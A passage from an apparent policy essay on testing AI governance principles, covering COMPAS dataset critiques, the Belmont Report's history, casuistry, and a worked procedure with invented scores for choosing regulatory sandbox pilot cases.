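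Suppose, as an invented example, that 180 of the 600 people who don't reoffend have high scores, and 260 of the 400 reoffenders do. The false positive rate is 30 per cent, and 59 per cent of high scorers reoffend. If the error adds 100 extra reoffenders, 65 of them with high scores, the share of high scorers who reoffend rises to 64 per cent. The false positive rate stays at 30 per cent because it is calculated only from people who don't reoffend. The error therefore doesn't change ProPublica's headline comparison, but it makes high scores look more reliable than they were. It also carried over to any new model trained on the downloaded data.

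Michelle Bao and colleagues raised broader objections in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), which *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises. The data's outcome label is a poor measure of reoffending because it comes from criminal records, and a person can commit a crime without being caught or be arrested without having committed one. No reliable record exists to correct it. The race labels are doubtful, and other variables, such as earlier arrests, may reflect racial bias in policing. Bao and colleagues also objected that researchers treated a criminal justice dataset as a purely technical exercise, although readers could take the results as advice about criminal justice. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, repeats the advice to stop using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods.

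Practice has changed only partly. *Beyond Incompatibility* acknowledges the objections but still reports results on COMPAS, labeling them a technical comparison only. Its method improved on an earlier one that other researchers had demonstrated on COMPAS, so readers needed the same data to compare the two. This is an example of lock-in by metric, in which researchers keep using data they know is poor because switching would make new methods harder to compare with earlier ones.

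*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still counted COMPAS among the three most common fairness datasets, but used it to question earlier results. Researchers usually train a handful of models and report how unfair each one is. Combining many models instead reduced the gap in false positive rates between groups to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, much smaller than the gaps in many published papers. Individual models varied so much that some of the unfairness researchers had reported, and then corrected, may have been due to chance. These results come from new models trained on the data, so they don't show that the COMPAS software itself is fair. Other researchers have built replacements for some of the old datasets. In 2021 Frances Ding and colleagues released one based on US census surveys, but it covers subjects such as income and employment, not crime.

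COMPAS influenced how researchers measure fairness much more than how governments define it. The word "fairness" in a list of principles is as broad as it was before. But someone who learns about fairness from COMPAS learns to compare error rates between groups of people who already have scores. That comparison misses people who give up on a benefits form, because they never get a score.

### Fetal research and the Belmont Report

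The closest historical parallel to a first pilot comes from medical ethics. In 1974 the US Congress created a National Commission to protect the human subjects of research, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress asked the Commission to identify basic ethical principles for all such research, but first to report on fetal research, within four months of its members taking office. It also suspended most federally funded research on living fetuses until the Commission reported. Congress chose fetal research because of the controversy over abortion, which the Supreme Court had legalised nationwide the year before, and not because it would be a good test of principles.

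The Commission published *Research on the Fetus* in 1975 and its general principles, the Belmont Report, in 1979. Those principles are respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. The Commission had already expressed something like all three in the fetal report, where it said that researchers should minimise harm, treat different classes of people fairly, and respect their subjects by obtaining informed consent. At first sight, this could suggest that the wording of the first report locked in the later principles.

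The records are mostly evidence against such a bias. In 1975 the commissioners presented those three principles as interim principles for research on people in general. They added a fourth that was specific to the case, respect for the human character of the fetus, and only that one was later dropped. Consent and the avoidance of harm were also much older than the Commission, since both were in the Nuremberg Code of 1947. And Congress had set much of the agenda before the commissioners looked at any case. In the 1974 law, it told them to consider informed consent, the balance of risks and benefits, and the selection of subjects, which are the three practical applications in the Belmont Report.

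The meaning of justice changed between the two reports. In 1975 the hard question was whether researchers could expose a fetus to more risk if the woman planned an abortion than if she planned to give birth, so fairness meant treating two classes of fetus equally. In 1979 justice was mainly about who bears the burdens of research and who benefits, and the examples were poor hospital patients and the men of Tuskegee. By then the Commission had also worked on research involving prisoners, children and people in mental institutions. Respect for persons may owe more to the early case. It includes a duty to protect those who can't decide for themselves, which fits children and some psychiatric patients at least as well as it fits a fetus.

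Fetal research, the first case, did have a lasting effect on regulation. The government wrote special regulations for it in 1975, and later separate ones for prisoners and children. The 1975 regulations covered the peculiarities of fetal research, which is probably one reason the general principles don't reflect them.

The wider field of medical research influenced the principles more than the first case did. The eleven commissioners included doctors, lawyers, ethicists and two behavioural scientists, but no sociologist or anthropologist. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials then imposed rules designed for medical research on social scientists, whom they had barely consulted. For example, an interviewer who wants to expose a corrupt official can't promise not to harm that person. The Commission had seen part of the problem, and in a footnote to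 the Belmont Report it declined to make policy on social experiments. The ethics committees that applied its principles were less careful.

### Is it a defect for a case to shape a principle?

Albert Jonsen, a member of the Commission, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on its staff, thought its work on cases deserved more credit than its principles. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they recalled that the members usually agreed about which research to allow but began to disagree when they explained why. If the members had deduced their conclusions from principles, disagreement about principles should have led to disagreement about conclusions. Jonsen and Toulmin inferred that the members were more certain about the cases than about the principles.

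Casuistry is reasoning from cases. It starts with a paradigm, a case so clear that hardly anyone disputes it, and compares harder cases with it. A rule that is certain in the paradigm becomes less certain as the circumstances of a case differ more from it. On this view, a principle summarizes what people have learned from cases. Only cases could have shaped it, so their influence is not a reason to object to it.

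The history of usury shows how a first case can bias a principle. The medieval church condemned lending at interest, and the typical case it had in mind was a loan to a neighbour in desperate need. Merchants' loans were different, because the lender gave up a profit or took a real risk for a borrower who was far from desperate. Over several centuries, casuists came to allow payment for the risk and the lost profit, while still condemning the exploitation of the poor. The early case biased the rule against ordinary commerce, and comparison with new cases corrected it.

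Tom Beauchamp, who drafted much of the Belmont Report as a staff member, disagreed with Jonsen and Toulmin's account. He said the commissioners relied on principles throughout and used cases to work out what those principles meant. This is compatible with the commissioners agreeing on cases but not on reasons, since people can share a principle such as avoiding harm and differ about the religious or philosophical theory behind it. The commissioners may have disagreed about those theories rather than about the principles, as Jonsen and Toulmin thought they had.

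*Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, first published in 1979 and the source of four principles that AI ethics later borrowed, defends principles on the grounds that a case alone doesn't show which of its features matter. Digi Yatra resembles a police search in its technology and an airline loyalty card in being voluntary. Deciding which resemblance matters requires some general idea, such as respect for people's choices. A settled paradigm can also be wrong. While doctors assumed that "doctor knows best", more cases of the same kind would only have reinforced that belief, but the principle of autonomy gave critics a reason to object.

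Beauchamp and Childress, however, revise principles and judgements about cases in light of each other, rather than treating principles as axioms. Each principle binds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. The two camps are therefore closer than their books suggest, since both let cases change principles. They differ mainly over whether to trust the principle or the judgement about the case when the two conflict.

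In 1990, the philosopher Henry Richardson described how a principle can change in response to a case and still be the same principle. He argued that applying norms by deduction rarely works because they conflict, and that weighing them against each other leaves too much to intuition. He proposed specifying norms instead, by adding details such as who must act, when, how and towards whom. The details must be relevant to the original norm, and anyone who satisfies the narrower version must also satisfy the original. The new version is justified because it fits better with the other norms people accept.

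The rule "a benefits office must give written reasons for a refusal within ten days" is a specification of the general norm "decision-makers must explain their decisions". An office that follows this rule has explained its decision. The general norm stays in force, so the police still have to explain an arrest even though the benefits rule doesn't apply to them.

### When shaping becomes bias

On Richardson's account, a rule can be shaped by a benefits office if it is a rule for benefits offices. The problem arises when this narrow version replaces the general rule. More broadly, an early case biases a principle when the principle depends on some fact about that case, the fact doesn't hold in other cases the principle governs, and the drafters have no separate reason to keep the principle. Jonsen and Toulmin could accept this, since a casuist who applied the rule for desperate neighbours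 to rich merchants was doing casuistry badly.

By this standard, India's accountability principle is not biased. It came from a sector with a strong supervisor, and the drafters rewrote it for sectors without one. "Innovation over restraint" is the most likely example of bias. It came from a sector where adoption was slow, a regulator could step in and firms could repay many losses. In policing and welfare, a mistake may deprive someone of liberty or food. The drafters gave a separate reason for the principle, that innovation serves national goals such as growth and competitiveness. That supports innovation in general but doesn't explain why it should take priority in close cases where the harm is irreversible.

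The first official test case did not bias the principles that followed in any of these three histories. India's airport evaluation does not appear in the later principles, and fetal research led to a separate regulation. A sector's list, a convenient dataset and a profession's habits had the lasting influence. COMPAS was a first case of a sort, but nobody chose it as a pilot. Three histories are too few to establish a general rule, and the result could easily be different for a pilot whose checklist or software everyone adopted.

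This kind of bias also matters less if someone is responsible for revising the principles. NITI Aayog wrote in 2021 that its principles would need updating as knowledge and technology advanced. India later replaced them, but without using the findings of its own test. The text of the Belmont Report has not changed since 1979. When American researchers wanted principles for studies of computer networks, where one experiment can affect millions of people who have never heard of it, they had to write a separate document, the Menlo Report of 2012. It kept the three Belmont principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

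## How should a governance body choose?

India's NITI Aayog tested its principles on a project it was already helping to build, and Singapore's central bank never compared its two banking uses with others it could have chosen. A body that wants a more informative test could follow these steps:

1. State exactly what is on trial.
2. List the candidate use cases, including some that nobody has offered.
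3. Score how far each candidate would strain each principle.
4. Screen the candidates for access to data, legal authority and the power to stop the pilot.
5. Choose the first case.
6. Write down, before the pilot starts, what would count as a failed principle.
7. Name a contrasting second case.
8. Publish the rejected candidates and the principles left untested.

The people who choose the pilot should be independent of the project's sponsor, and people affected by the AI system should have a say from the start. Most of these steps have some support in published guidance, but the procedure as a whole is untested.

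CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026) collects the views of officials, lawyers and researchers who attended a workshop in Brussels or sent written comments. Several of them thought selecting projects was the most consequential decision in designing a regulatory sandbox. The contributors wanted authorities to choose deliberately between new systems that raise difficult questions, mature systems that many organisations will soon use, and a mix of the two.

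### Who chooses, and what are they testing?

A pilot's purpose could be stated as "We are testing whether two trained officials, given the accountability principle and the same case file, agree on who must answer for a wrong decision," because "We are testing our AI principles in welfare" is too vague. For this test, the software and the office's staffing stay fixed during the pilot.

Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a survey of sandboxes with advice on running them, also recommends that organisers define the critical question tightly at the start. One contributor to the Brussels exercise objected that a sandbox isn't a scientific experiment, since it usually has no research question, hypothesis or method that would give reproducible results. That is a fair description of many sandboxes, but the same contributor wanted every application to name the issue it would test, and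 any governance body can require that.

A clear question can still be the wrong one. For *Lessons Learned from Sandboxing, Piloting and Policy Experimentation with AI*, Miller (2025) interviewed ten people about public digital projects for the United Nations. One of them, Gianluca Misuraca, warned that a badly designed sandbox can produce seemingly very good results that don't answer the right questions.

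NITI Aayog had a stake in Digi Yatra's success. Norway's data protection authority divides the work of choosing among applicants more carefully. According to the Datasphere Initiative, an internal group interviews all applicants, and an outside group, including the equality ombud and a trade union, helps assess the public benefit. A committee of the authority's managers then decides. For a test of principles, the sponsor should supply facts about its project but have no vote, and the people who drafted the principles should not be a majority of the voters.

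appliedAI Institute for Europe's *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?* recommends a different separation, between the staff who run a sandbox and those who enforce the law. Its concern is that cautious inspectors will discourage experiments. That may be right, but it doesn't deal with the sponsor's influence. An innovation unit that has to attract companies may prefer friendly ones with easy products.

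People affected by a system can point out harms that its owner has not noticed. A claimants' group, for example, could tell a benefits office about people who gave up on its online form. CybeRights Center recommends giving representatives of such groups seats on the deciding committees, along with money, accessible documents and enough time. It also wants authorities to hear from people who know nothing about AI or regulation. A seat does not give representatives a veto, and affected people may disagree with each other, so the body should publish their objections with its reasons for the choice.

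The list of candidates should draw on purchasing records, complaints and news reports as well as offers from project owners. The list may be shorter for a sandbox under the EU's AI Act. According to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*, the draft would admit only systems that are not yet on the market or are undergoing significant modification. A police system that has run unchanged for years could not enter, even if testing it might reveal a lot about a principle.

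### Scoring four candidates

Suppose a government wants to test NITI Aayog's seven principles and has four candidates: a voluntary face check at airports, a chatbot that answers tax questions, software that scores welfare claimants for possible fraud, and a police system that searches for faces in camera footage.

A score of 0 means the principle does not apply to the use case. A score of 1 means the principle applies but people mostly agree on what it requires. A score of 2 means that they disagree, or that the principle conflicts with another important aim. Coverage is the share of principles that score 2. All the scores here are invented.

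| Principle | Airport face check | Tax chatbot | Welfare fraud scoring | Police face search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Equality | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Accountability | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive human values | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Coverage** | **1 of 7** | **2 of 7** | **5 of 7** | **6 of 7** |

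The airport check scores 2 only for privacy, because security agencies may want the images of passengers' faces. The chatbot scores 2 for safety and reliability, because a wrong answer could lead to a penalty for a taxpayer, and 2 for accountability, because the tax office might refuse to take responsibility for the answer.

Welfare scoring raises a dispute about transparency, since an explanation that helps an innocent claimant may also help a dishonest one. Privacy scores only 1 because the office in this example already holds the records lawfully, and safety scores 1 because an investigator checks every case before any payment changes. For the police search, the scorers counted the dispute about unequal false matches under non-discrimination and not again under equality.

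Adding up each column would be a mistake, because the total doesn't show how many principles a use case strains. The airport check and the chatbot both total 8, although the chatbot strains twice as many principles. A use case with three scores of 2 and four of 0 would strain three principles but total only 6, which is less than the 7 for a use case that scores 1 on all seven principles and strains none.

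To assess a pair of cases, the body takes the higher score for each principle:

| Pair | Principles strained | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Police search and welfare scoring | 7 | None |
| Police search and airport check | 6 | Equality |
| Police search and tax chatbot | 6 | Equality |
| Welfare scoring and airport check | 6 | Safety |
| Welfare scoring and tax chatbot | 6 | Privacy |
| Airport check and tax chatbot | 3 | Equality, non-discrimination, transparency, human values |

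Police search and welfare scoring are the only pair of cases that together strain all seven principles. Welfare claimants know they are dealing with the welfare office and can receive a letter, whereas people in camera footage may never learn that the police searched for them. Because the cases differ in this way, a finding that appears in both is less likely to be peculiar to one. Waiting for the second case before revising the principles also reduces the risk of lock-in.

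### Screening the candidates

The body should next rule out candidates that it cannot test properly or safely. Its evaluators need to see the data, the operating rules and some real decisions. The body needs legal authority to run the trial and use the personal data involved. Someone other than the sponsor needs the power to stop the trial.

EU governments endorsed something close to the last requirement on 4 December 2026 by agreeing on common principles for sandboxes. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the text calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. The original proposal was, according to Europalov, for areas that EU law does not yet cover, so AI sandboxes depend mainly on the AI Act. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 58*, an authority that authorises real-world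 testing in a sandbox must agree on the terms and safeguards with participants.

The body should score candidates before screening them. If it first removes every candidate whose owner will not cooperate, it may lose the hardest cases before anyone records what they could have tested. Scoring requires only a general understanding of the use, so the body can score the police search without seeing police data.

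If the police then refuse to provide data, the government can still strain six principles by pairing welfare scoring with either of the two remaining cases. But it must say which principle it has left out, which is safety if it chooses the airport check and privacy if it chooses the chatbot.

The airport check is probably the better second case. Developers can test much of a system's reliability in a laboratory, but a dispute over who may obtain images of people's faces is easier to examine at an organisation that holds them. If the government can afford to run all three remaining cases, together they would test all seven principles, though not the police search.

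### How to game the scores

A sponsor who wants the airport check to win could influence the result without stating anything false. If the sponsor describes the project as a database of faces that security agencies can obtain, rather than as a camera at a gate, an honest scorer might also give transparency and human values a 2, which would raise the coverage from one principle to three. The sponsor could also leave a strong rival off the list.

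The wording of the principles also affects the result. Equality and non-discrimination overlap, so someone who scores them separately may count one dispute about fairness twice. If the government merged them and kept the higher score, the police search would strain all six remaining principles by itself, while welfare scoring would strain only four.

The claim that police search and welfare scoring together cover every principle depends on three of their 14 scores, and these are the ones to check most carefully. Only police search strains safety and privacy, and only welfare scoring strains equality. Both use cases score 2 for non-discrimination, transparency, accountability and human values, so lowering one of those scores would not change the pair's coverage.

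Several precautions would make manipulation harder:

- Two people score each candidate separately, and at least one of them represents those whom the systems affect.
- Every 2 comes with a sentence naming the disagreement, such as "the office and claimants disagree about whether to disclose the score".
- The body publishes both sets of scores and shows whether the choice would change if a decisive score did.
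- The same people score the chosen case again after the pilot.

The second scoring would show how good the first was. If a principle scored 1 beforehand but caused a serious dispute in the pilot, the scorers missed something and may have missed it in the rejected cases too. CybeRights Center also recommends peer review among the officials who run a sandbox, to limit individual bias. The scores are still judgements rather than measurements, but scoring makes people explain judgements they would otherwise make privately.

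### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before the pilot, the organisers should separate results that count against a principle from results that count only against the project. For welfare scoring, they might write:

| Principle | Counts against the principle | Counts only against the project |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Assessors disagree about whether claimants must learn why the software flagged them | Assessors agree that claimants must learn this, but the office does not tell them |
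| Accountability | The principle gives a duty to an official who has no power to correct a score | The official has the power but ignores complaints |
| Non-discrimination | Two reasonable readings of "bias" lead to opposite verdicts on the same error rates | Every reasonable reading shows that the software is biased |

They also need enough files to find a problem. Suppose honest assessors would disagree about the transparency principle in one file out of ten. If the files are independent, the chance of finding no disagreement in 20 files is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. With 40 files, it falls to about 1.5 per cent. A single disagreement may be a mistake, so the organisers could count only those that remain after the assessors compare their reasons.

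CADE reports that, under the draft EU rules, an authority would have to agree with each participant on a plan that sets out objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards. The plan could also state the conditions for failure.

People disagree more about what should happen after a failure. CybeRights Center recommends agreeing in advance not to use failed cases to justify relaxing or simplifying the rules. The concern is reasonable, because a company that finds a duty expensive could present its own failure as proof that the duty is unworkable. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets the proposal behind the new EU principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

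But a complete ban goes too far for a test of principles, because such a test can succeed only if the drafters are willing to act on failures. The ban could also push policy toward weaker rules, since the contributor who proposed it excluded serious failures as input to policy but accepted almost every other kind of sandbox result, including easy successes.

CybeRights Center distinguishes simplifying a rule, which makes it clearer, from relaxing it, which lowers the standard. Using this distinction leads to a better agreement. A failure may justify rewording the rule or giving the duty to someone else, but reducing the protection itself requires a separate reason, and cost or inconvenience alone is not enough.

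### Should the first case be low-risk or high-risk?

Starting with a low-risk case is usually quicker, and it is safer because staff's early mistakes do little damage. Miller describes a digital platform for Kazakhstan's electricity industry that the energy ministry tested in two stages. For a month, only ministry staff and industry associations used it. Employees of ten large power plants then joined for several more months. The organisers could fix many ordinary faults before a larger group encountered them, although this was not a test of AI principles.

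However, passing an easy case provides little evidence that the principles are good, and the harder case may never follow. Miller suggests that people overload a first pilot because they fear that nobody will fund another. In Bangladesh, a project to help small businesses tried to work on markets, services, finance and skills at once, and eventually had to concentrate on finance. If nobody will fund a second pilot, starting with an easy case is a poor plan too, because the hard principles will stay untested.

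A high-risk case is more informative, and weak principles would do the most damage there. Rhema Vaithianathan, another of Miller's interviewees, develops tools that help social workers decide which reports about children to investigate. She said that careful projects of this kind take several years, and argued that doing without such tools is worse because unaided decisions are likely to be more biased and less consistent. Others may weigh that comparison differently, since she builds the tools, but the existing system can also harm people.

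The objection to starting there is that a pilot can hurt people who never agreed to take part and can make a questionable use look legitimate. By the end of a police trial, the force may have bought cameras and trained its officers, so it may keep using the cameras even after a critical report. Contributors to CybeRights Center's note warned against admitting well-resourced applicants who want something close to official approval. Under the EU draft, the closing documents would not certify that a system complies with the AI Act, but a company could leave that out of its advertising. One contributor also wanted outsiders harmed by a system in a sandbox to have a clear way to hold the state liable.

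The body can resolve part of this dispute by separating the risk of the use from the risk of the pilot. Miller divides testing into four phases: technical tests by the developers, a sandbox with selected users, a field pilot with ordinary users, and normal operation. Welfare fraud scoring is a high-risk use, but the office can run the software on closed cases without showing any score to an investigator. Nobody loses money, and assessors can still check whether they agree on what the transparency principle requires.

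Tests on closed cases cannot show whether investigators trust the score too much or whether claimants manage to complain. The office also knows the outcome only for people it investigated, so it cannot tell how much fraud the software would miss among everyone else. The appliedAI Institute for Europe argues that theories and simulations often cannot resolve practical uncertainties, and that without real-world tests a sandbox may deal only with simple or purely formal legal questions. This argument is convincing for questions about how people behave, but less so for an ambiguous word, which assessors can find on paper.

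The best pilot is usually a high-risk use tested first on closed cases, where it can do no harm. The body should allow live decisions only after it has dealt with the problems found in that test, and should begin with a few people who have a quick way to appeal. Rehearsing on a low-risk use beforehand is reasonable if the high-risk pilot already has a budget and a date.

Some uses should not reach a live pilot. If the government doubts that police face search is acceptable in any form, it can give assessors a written description and ask whether the principles would forbid it. If the assessors cannot tell, the government has found an important gap in its principles without running any searches.

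### One deep case or many shallow ones?

A body also has to decide how many cases to run and how realistic to make them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists eligibility criteria and the level of realism as separate design choices. The table compares four designs, and its costs are rough judgements.

| Design | Cost | What it can show | What it misses |
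|---|---|---|---|
| One deep case | High, with long access to staff and data | How a principle works through rules, software, decisions and complaints | Whether the findings hold elsewhere |
| Themed group | Highest in total, though the cases can share experts | Which differences between cases change what a principle requires | Principles outside the theme |
| Many short scenarios | Low for each scenario | Ambiguous wording and conflicts between principles | What people do in practice, and who gets hurt |
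| Harmless proxies | Moderate | Whether a measurement method works, even under attack | Whether the result carries over to the real risk |

The French data protection authority has chosen one sector for each round of its sandbox, starting with digital health, then educational technology and then AI in public services. appliedAI Institute for Europe also favours themed groups, because experts can concentrate on one subject and participants can learn from each other. It suggests organising the groups by industry, technology or legal requirement.

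A group of use cases that share a requirement is the most useful for testing principles. Five health products may all raise the same privacy problem, but comparing a hospital tool, a hiring tool and a benefits tool would show whether "human oversight" means the same thing in different settings. Britain's AI Airlock did something similar within medicine by grouping several products under each regulatory question.

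The designs also work well in sequence. A body could start with several hundred short scenarios covering all its principles, as researchers did when they stress-tested chatbot specifications, and look for wording that assessors interpret differently. It could then spend most of its money on one or two deep cases that strain the principles assessors disagreed about most. Miller gives similar advice about AI products, saying that public bodies can try many ideas in early technical tests but should let only a few into sandboxes and field pilots, each with a narrow scope.

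Proxies are most useful for the parts of a case that are too dangerous to test directly. For example, a police force could search for volunteers in a collection of other volunteers' photographs. This would measure false matches without putting strangers under suspicion, but it could not test what the police owe to people who never consented.

### Where published guidance would choose differently

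appliedAI Institute for Europe wants sandboxes to give priority to systems that are highly novel, legally uncertain and useful to society. Among the four candidates, this would probably favour the tax chatbot if it used a recent language model, because police forces and welfare offices have used the other technologies for years. But the chatbot strains only two of the seven principles.

The selection criteria depend on the purpose of the pilot. An authority that wants to help new products reach the market should look for novelty, but a body testing principles has less reason to, because a principle can also be hard to apply to an old technology. If two candidates have the same coverage, the body can choose the one with more legal uncertainty, since it is more likely to learn something that a court or regulator has not already settled. CybeRights Center's criteria are closer to coverage scoring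 because they emphasise genuine uncertainty, sensitivity to fundamental rights and public interest over an applicant's resources.

The guides mostly agree on the need for a precise question, a plan fixed in advance and a role for affected people. That agreement has some value, but it rests more on experience and opinion than on comparisons between projects. Contributors to CybeRights Center's note say that sandboxes have spread without much replicable proof of their effects. Miller's interviews also have a selection problem. Organisers contacted several people about the projects in Bangladesh and Kazakhstan, but only one from each agreed to take part, and those who did not may have had less favourable stories.

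### Publishing failures and rejected cases

People who run a pilot have good reasons to keep quiet about failures, since the company may lose customers and officials may lose their budget. But a failure can show where a safeguard stops working, which a success may not. CybeRights Center recommends that authorities treat an absence of failures as a sign of under-reporting. That is too strong for one small pilot, which may simply have gone well, but it is sensible to suspect under-reporting when a sandbox has completed 20 projects without a failure.

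The Datasphere Initiative recommends reviewing successes and problems at the end, publishing a report, and archiving methods and findings for later organisers. Because companies could object to publication, appliedAI Institute for Europe would require them to agree before entry that the main findings can be published, with confidential details in a separate section. Some companies would then stay away, but this is usually acceptable in a test of public principles, because people cannot use findings they are not allowed to read to revise those principles.

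The same report should also list the rejected candidates, although CybeRights Center's 44 recommendations do not include this step. In the example, the government could write: "We rejected police face search because the police would not provide data. It would have strained six principles. We tested welfare scoring and the airport check instead, and neither seriously tested safety." This explanation takes a few minutes to write, gives legislators a reason to ask the police for the data, and stops a minister from announcing that all seven principles have passed.
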